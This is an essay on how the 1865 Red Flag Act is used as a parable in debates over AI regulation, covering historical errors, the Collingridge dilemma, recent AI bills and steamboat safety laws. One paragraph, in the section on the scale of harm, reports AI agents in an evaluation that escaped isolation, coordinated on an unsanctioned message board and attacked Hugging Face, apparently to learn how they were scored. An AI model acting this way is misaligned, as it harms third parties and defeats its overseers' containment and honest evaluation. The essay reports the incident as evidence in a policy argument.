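These writers want different policies, but their arguments draw on six shared premises. Few of them use all six.

1. Parliament made the rule before anyone knew what the technology would be used for. The Act's wording, meant for traction engines, later caught petrol and electric cars. *Boiler Wrecks* supports this well. It argues that lawmakers could have anticipated better brakes, lights and horns, but that even experts in 1865 could not easily have predicted how small the machines would become.

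2. The rule answered the worst fear. The best evidence is the flag itself, which probably came from peers who thought the bill too weak. But the fear had some basis, since there had been fatal accidents.

3. The rule took away the technology's main benefit. Howell identifies this benefit as speed, and a car that has to stay behind a person on foot cannot outrun a horse. The walker alone would have cancelled the car's advantage, whatever the speed limit. This is persuasive for cars and light steam carriages, but much less so for traction engines.

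4. Established industries gained. Kyprianou, a law student who applies the story to self-driving cars on an Open University blog, says that stagecoach and railway interests pushed for the Act. The debates of 1865 contain little evidence of this, but in 1896 some members defended the horse trades openly. Dr Tanner asked the House to consider London's cab drivers, one of whom had just told a constable not to let him vote for "those blessed autos". Another Irish member, J. Daly, feared for his country's horse breeders. Neither stopped the bill.

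Other laws support the argument better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, as a greater danger of technology-specific safety laws than unwise standards. It cites a 1919 New York law that limited the working hours of women who operated lifts. The governor said he was protecting their health, but women complained that the real aim was to give their jobs to men. In the AI version of this argument, the supposed winners are usually the largest AI companies. Critics of SB 1047 feared that start-ups could not afford to comply, while these companies could.

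5. Other countries went ahead. Henry Chaplin told the Commons in 1896 that England was "greatly behind other countries", and French firms had indeed been selling cars for several years. OpenAI's modern equivalent is about investment. It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to go into AI projects, and warned that the money would flow to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it.

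6. The rule outlived its reason. Parliament kept renewing the Act, so its speed limits still applied when cars reached Britain more than twenty years later. *Law Proofing the Future* calls this problem ossification, and warns that it can lock in technologies that will soon be out of date.

Even if all six premises are true, they don't prove that the law caused Britain to lose its car industry. That conclusion also requires the law to have caused the foreign lead, and historians disagree about how much it contributed.

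### Factual errors in the retellings

Most of these accounts get at least one fact wrong.

| Claim | Where it appears | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament wrote the Act for cars | OpenAI, Walsh, Kyprianou | The Act dealt with traction engines and came 21 years before Benz's first practical car. |
| Motorists needed a flag until 1896 | Walsh, Kyprianou, *Boiler Wrecks* | Parliament dropped the flag in England in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead. Some counties kept the flag. |
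| Parliament repealed the Act in 1896 | AEI (2025), Kyprianou | The 1896 Act only exempted light locomotives. The 1865 Act was still up for renewal in 1922. |
| Europe and the United States both had red flag rules for cars | AEI (2024) | The Red Flag Act was British. Vermont had a similar law for two years. |
| Britain had an early lead in cars and lost it | Asia Business Daily, *Boiler Wrecks* | Germany and France led from the start. Britain had no car manufacturer in 1895. |
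| Railway and coach interests were behind the Act | Kyprianou, *Boiler Wrecks* | Farmers and engine owners asked for the bill. |
| The Act set the first speed limits in figures | *Boiler Wrecks* | The Act of 1861 had already set limits of 10 and 5 mph. |

Some of these mistakes are understandable, since even Chaplin spoke in 1896 as if the law still required the flag. *Boiler Wrecks* introduces the Act as a response to the "newfangled horseless carriage", but later correctly explains that Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind.

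The error about cars matters most to the argument. Correcting it removes the claim that lawmakers saw a car and panicked. The corrected story is in one way a better warning, because a rule for heavy farm engines ended up restricting a very different machine that nobody in Parliament could have known about. But it also makes the damage look smaller, since the law could have held back cars for at most ten years, rather than the thirty-one the parable usually implies.

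Vermont is the main American example of a red flag law in these accounts, and both Kyprianou and AEI's 2025 article mention it. In 1894 the state required anyone in charge of a steam-powered road vehicle, except a road roller, to send a "person of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile ahead, nearly four times the distance in the British Act of 1865. The law did not apply to petrol cars, and Vermont repealed it two years later. OpenAI leaves Vermont out of its contrast between British obstruction and American encouragement, but one short-lived state law does little to weaken that contrast.

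## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### Too early or too old

By 1865, farmers were already moving traction engines from field to field, people had died in accidents, and the Red Flag Act was Parliament's second attempt at rules. The parable is therefore wrong that Parliament acted too early in the case of traction engines. The law caused trouble for cars because it was old. Its definition covered any vehicle not moved by an animal, and Parliament didn't narrow it until 1896.

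The problem of when to regulate a technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), drawing on studies of nuclear power and pollution and on the history of the car. A technology is easiest to control early, when "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes slow because other technologies come to depend on the new one, which Collingridge called entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track, and notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. This matters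 for the Red Flag Act because 1865 was fairly late for the traction engine but two decades too early for the car.

Nordmann (2010) points out in *A forensics of wishing* that Collingridge wanted a kind of continuing control that would stop the dilemma from arising, and did not hope to escape it by predicting the future. Nor did he take the dilemma as a reason to give up or wait. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and making decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies this to AI and calls for rules that adapt to new evidence. Liebert and Schmidt object that nobody might develop new technologies if governments took Collingridge's criteria seriously.

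Collingridge devised his test for machines, but it also applies to statutes. The Red Flag Act was easy to pass but very hard to correct, so it became entrenched before the car did.

Parliament might not have done better to wait. Without an Act in 1865, engine owners would have stayed under the Home Secretary's night-only orders, which the farmers were trying to escape. Knowing about a harm also doesn't always lead to action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies, which learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them for decades.

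*Law Proofing the Future* replies that waiting does not leave a legal gap, because the general law on injury, fraud and contract already applies to new machines. It argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". The early history of motoring gives this view some support. Under the Highway Act 1835, police could charge anyone with "furious driving", and the motorist John Scott-Montagu preferred that charge to a fixed speed limit because it punished dangerous drivers and left the others alone. But constables had judged whether driving was furious partly by how hard the horse was working, and a car at the same speed showed no exertion. Someone had to decide what counted as furious driving in a car before the old offence could be applied to motorists.

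A narrower definition would have helped more. The three-ton limit of 1896 separated cars from traction engines well enough, and Parliament could have set a similar limit in 1865 for the light steam carriages that already existed. AI has no measure like weight that stays useful for long. The vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 used training cost and computing power, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* shows how quickly a capable model could fall below both thresholds. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 3% of the bill's computing threshold and reportedly cost $6.3 million, yet outscored frontier models only a few months older on one benchmark. An early draft of the bill would have covered any model expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after technology firms objected.

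That leaves regular review, which *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also favours, recommending that regulation stay flexible enough to follow what people learn. The case supports this, but an expiry date does little good if members can renew a law in a batch with dozens of others, without anyone having to defend what it says. The Red Flag Act had a sunset clause, and Parliament kept renewing it. Much the same happened to the Motor Car Act 1903, which set a 20 mph limit and was due to expire after three years. In 1906 a Royal Commission advised dropping that limit for light cars and introducing one of 12 mph in villages, at dangerous corners and in other places that called for caution, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*. Parliament went on extending the Act until the Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced it.

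### The scale of the harm

The engines of 1865 frightened horses and killed people a few at a time, in local accidents. Many people who want early rules for AI fear much larger harm, including harm that nobody could undo. If they are right, the Red Flag Act is a poor guide, because its critics are judging a mistake that Parliament was able to correct after Britain had lost some years.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains when regulators can recover from a late start. Pollution regulators have usually started late, letting millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making anyone clean them up, and have still caught up over time. The article counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or permanent damage. It also finds that regulators do better when the way a technology causes harm is familiar,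 even if the technology is new, and worse with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities and with risks that depend heavily on how people respond. Bolting horses were a familiar danger when the Red Flag Act was passed, but general-purpose AI belongs with the harder cases, so lawmakers are less likely to write a good rule early and less likely to be able to repair the damage from having none.

The usual reply is that the worst harms from AI are speculative. *Boiler Wrecks* reports that critics of SB 1047 thought its costs were out of proportion to such harms. This objection has force, because people can imagine almost any technology ending in disaster, and a government that acted on every such scenario would permit very little. Members of Parliament in 1865, by contrast, had actual fatal accidents to debate.

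People debating AI regulation can now point to incidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. So the fear that AI systems will escape the limits their developers set is no longer speculative. The case gives much less support to the further claim that such an escape could do irreversible harm, since investigators could afterwards reconstruct what happened. That claim still depends on argument and on forecasts of what more capable systems could do.

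### Cars after 1896

The parable normally stops when Parliament frees the car. What happened next is relevant to both sides.

The Motor Car Act 1903, in force from January 1904, raised the speed limit from 14 to 20 mph but also imposed new duties. Owners had to register each car with the county or borough council and display its number. Drivers had to be at least 17 and hold a licence, which cost five shillings and required no test. The Act also created an offence of reckless driving, and new regulations covered brakes. Some motorists resented these rules, and the Automobile Club split over whether to accept any speed limit. But car use kept growing in the years before the First World War. Registration evidently did not stop people from buying cars, though nobody can say how many more they might have bought without it.

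Other proposals went much further. In July 1908, one member asked the government to consider warning makers that, after a certain date, it would register no car capable of more than 20 mph (Hansard, 1908). Harold Cox suggested banning from the roads any vehicle that could exceed 15 mph on the level. Both proposals would have limited what a vehicle could do, whoever drove it, and both came from complaints about speed, dust and damaged roads. Two years earlier, Colonel Warde had called the dust a danger to health (Hansard, 1906). The Royal Commission had found that well-built roads produced far less dust, so better road surfaces could have prevented much of it without slowing cars.

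According to *Traffic in Towns*, a 1963 government study, road accidents killed 6,709 people in Britain in 1962, including 761 children. Holding cars to walking pace would have prevented most of these deaths, but it would also have removed most of the reason for having cars. The figure does not show that the Act of 1896 was a mistake, because horses and carts killed people too. A fair test would compare deaths per mile travelled before and after the change. Still, any assessment that counts the years British manufacturers lost should also include the deaths caused by cars.

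The same study predicted that most voters would soon own cars, and that governments would become increasingly preoccupied with what car owners wanted. This is entrenchment as Collingridge described it. In 1896 Parliament could have imposed almost any condition on motor cars, because hardly anyone owned one. By the 1960s ministers knew far more about the harm cars did but were much less free to act on it.

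### Which AI rules resemble the flag

Under the Red Flag Act, the flag warned people that a vehicle was coming, and the walker and speed limits kept it slow. Current AI laws in California and New York mostly serve to warn people, while a bill now before the US Congress would do something closer to slowing AI down.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes both state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, an article in the magazine Reason (2026), describes the bill's terms.

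| Feature | Red Flag Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Every self-propelled road vehicle | Developers of large frontier models | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits |
| Warning or disclosure | A red flag, sixty yards ahead | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Not its main purpose |
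| Limit on performance | 4 mph in the country, 2 mph in towns | None in these duties | A ban, and a pause in advanced AI development |
| Constant human attendance | A crew of three, one of them on foot | None in these duties | Not its main purpose |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Not its main purpose |

The state laws are more like the number plate requirement of 1903 than the red flag, because they have no equivalent of the speed limit, which did the most harm to the car. A motorist who obeyed the Act of 1865 could not outpace a pedestrian, whereas a developer can publish a safety framework and still release a model as fast and as capable as it likes. New York's reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which partly addresses the worry about start-ups.

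The comparison holds in one respect, because both engine owners and AI companies have faced rules that vary from place to place. After 1878, each English county could set its own fees for engines and the hours when they were banned from its roads, and AI companies now face different rules in different states. But AI companies can sometimes satisfy two states at once. If one state requires incident reports within 72 hours and another allows longer, a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. An engine owner who obeyed one county's hours still could not drive in the next county during its own ban.

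Disclosure laws are more likely to fail by doing too little. *Boiler Wrecks* describes how the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required sellers to list ingredients truthfully but still let them claim that a medicine cured cancer. Regulators had to find harmful products after they were on sale. The article also cites Facebook as a reason to doubt that technology companies can assess themselves, since it had assured regulators about privacy before the Cambridge Analytica scandal affected 87 million of its users. The California and New York laws have the same weakness if a company publishes a poor framework or ignores the one it published.

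The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks much more like the Red Flag Act, and is stricter in one respect because it would stop some systems altogether. Its list of "precursor" traits deserves the closest attention, because it could cover systems that nobody had in mind, as the Red Flag Act's definition did with machines. Reason makes a stronger claim in its headline, that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would reduce the risk of overreach if the drafters could define such systems clearly.

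Supporters of a ban have a good answer to the rest of the comparison. Parliament took away the car's main benefit by accident, but the bill is meant to prevent superintelligence, so its sponsors would not see that result as an objection. To use the Red Flag Act against them, a critic must first show that most of the dangers of superintelligence would turn out to be tolerable or correctable, as the car's did, which is the point the two sides dispute.

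### Restraint in one country

Even if a rule is wise, a country that adopts it alone could lose the industry without making anyone safer. French carmakers gained customers and experience while British law kept cars slow, and Britons later bought French cars. Critics of SB 1047 likewise warned that it would push AI development abroad.

The Red Flag Act deprived British car makers of a home market to learn in, but it still protected people in Britain. It applied to roads, so a French car in Kent had to go as slowly as an English one, even though Paris had no such rule. A rule on how companies may use AI within a country works in roughly this way, but a rule on developing AI does not, because a model built elsewhere can cause harm across a border within seconds.

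This difference also gives governments a motive to cooperate that they never had with cars. Britain did not need to ask France to slow its cars down, since a car in Paris could not endanger anyone in England. If an advanced AI system could endanger every country, each government has a reason to want limits on the others and may accept limits itself in return.

Whether governments will do so is uncertain. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The meeting shows that the two governments can discuss limits, but it fell well short of an agreement in which each could check the other's compliance. Without such checks, the competition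 argument keeps much of its force.

### American steamboats

People who favour earlier regulation have their own example from the age of steam, the steamboat. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* travelled up the Hudson in 1807, and steamboats spread quickly along American rivers. Builders used whatever designs they liked, and crews raced each other for passengers. Congress passed no steamboat safety law until 1838. *Boiler Wrecks* links each of Congress's three main steamboat safety Acts to a disaster.

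| Disaster | Deaths | Act that followed | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 25 April 1838 | About 150 dead or missing, of some 260 to 280 aboard | July 1838 | Compulsory inspection, by inspectors whom local judges appointed |
| *Henry Clay*, 28 July 1852 | At least 70, of about 500 | August 1852 | Pressure tests for boilers, licences for pilots and engineers |
| *Sultana*, 27 April 1865 | More than 1,700, of over 2,400 | February 1871 | A national inspection service, with power to limit passenger numbers |

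The first Act had vague standards and too few qualified inspectors. Judges knew little about steamboats, and most people who did were disqualified because they had money in the business. The *Henry Clay* had two lifeboats, and an inspector had presumably approved the lifeboats, since the ship's surviving officers were acquitted of manslaughter. The Act of 1852 was far more exact but did not forbid racing. The *Sultana* sailed with a badly patched boiler and far too many passengers. By then, according to the article, the main problem was that people were breaking the law, so Congress turned to enforcement.

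This is a strong case against waiting for disasters, but it has gaps. The figures cover three wrecks, not steamboat travel as a whole. To know how well each Act worked, we would need the deaths per passenger carried before and after it. *Boiler Wrecks* concedes that the Act of 1838, which promised only "better security" for passengers, may have been a success on those terms. It also does not estimate what the stricter rules cost the owners, although that cost is the point of the red flag story.

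### Choosing a precedent

A writer who starts with the Red Flag Act will probably warn against regulation, while one who starts with the *Sultana* will probably call for more of it. Either account can be factually accurate and still mislead, because the writer chose the example knowing how it ended.

*Law Proofing the Future* discusses the printing press, magazines and lifts, and mentions panics over novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. Most of these are media, and the main fear was for people's morals. Such a selection will make lawmakers look foolish. *Boiler Wrecks* covers steamboats, medicines, meat and road engines, and treats all the early laws as failures of some kind, so its examples cannot show how often early laws succeed.

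*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes in controlling technological risk, because engineers built several layers of safety into both. It puts the deaths from Chernobyl at about 35 soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 from later cancers, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article presents this as evidence that strict precaution works, but an opponent of precaution could use the same figures to argue that fear of reactors kept coal plants open and caused deaths.

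To draw a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every safety law that a few countries passed within twenty years of a technology's first commercial use. The sample should include laws that are still in force and get little attention, such as compulsory number plates, as well as technologies that lawmakers left alone. It should also cover machines, medicines, chemicals and media in reasonable proportion, and include some cases of permanent harm. For each case, the researcher would record deaths and injuries, how fast people adopted the technology, what happened to producers at home and abroad, and how long lawmakers took to correct a bad rule.

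In a sample of early regulations, the hardest cases to record would be those that left no trace, such as an inventor who never started because of the law, or an accident that an inspector prevented. The sample would also be better evidence of the drawbacks of early rules than of the harm they might prevent with AI, because it could not include harm on a scale that has never occurred.
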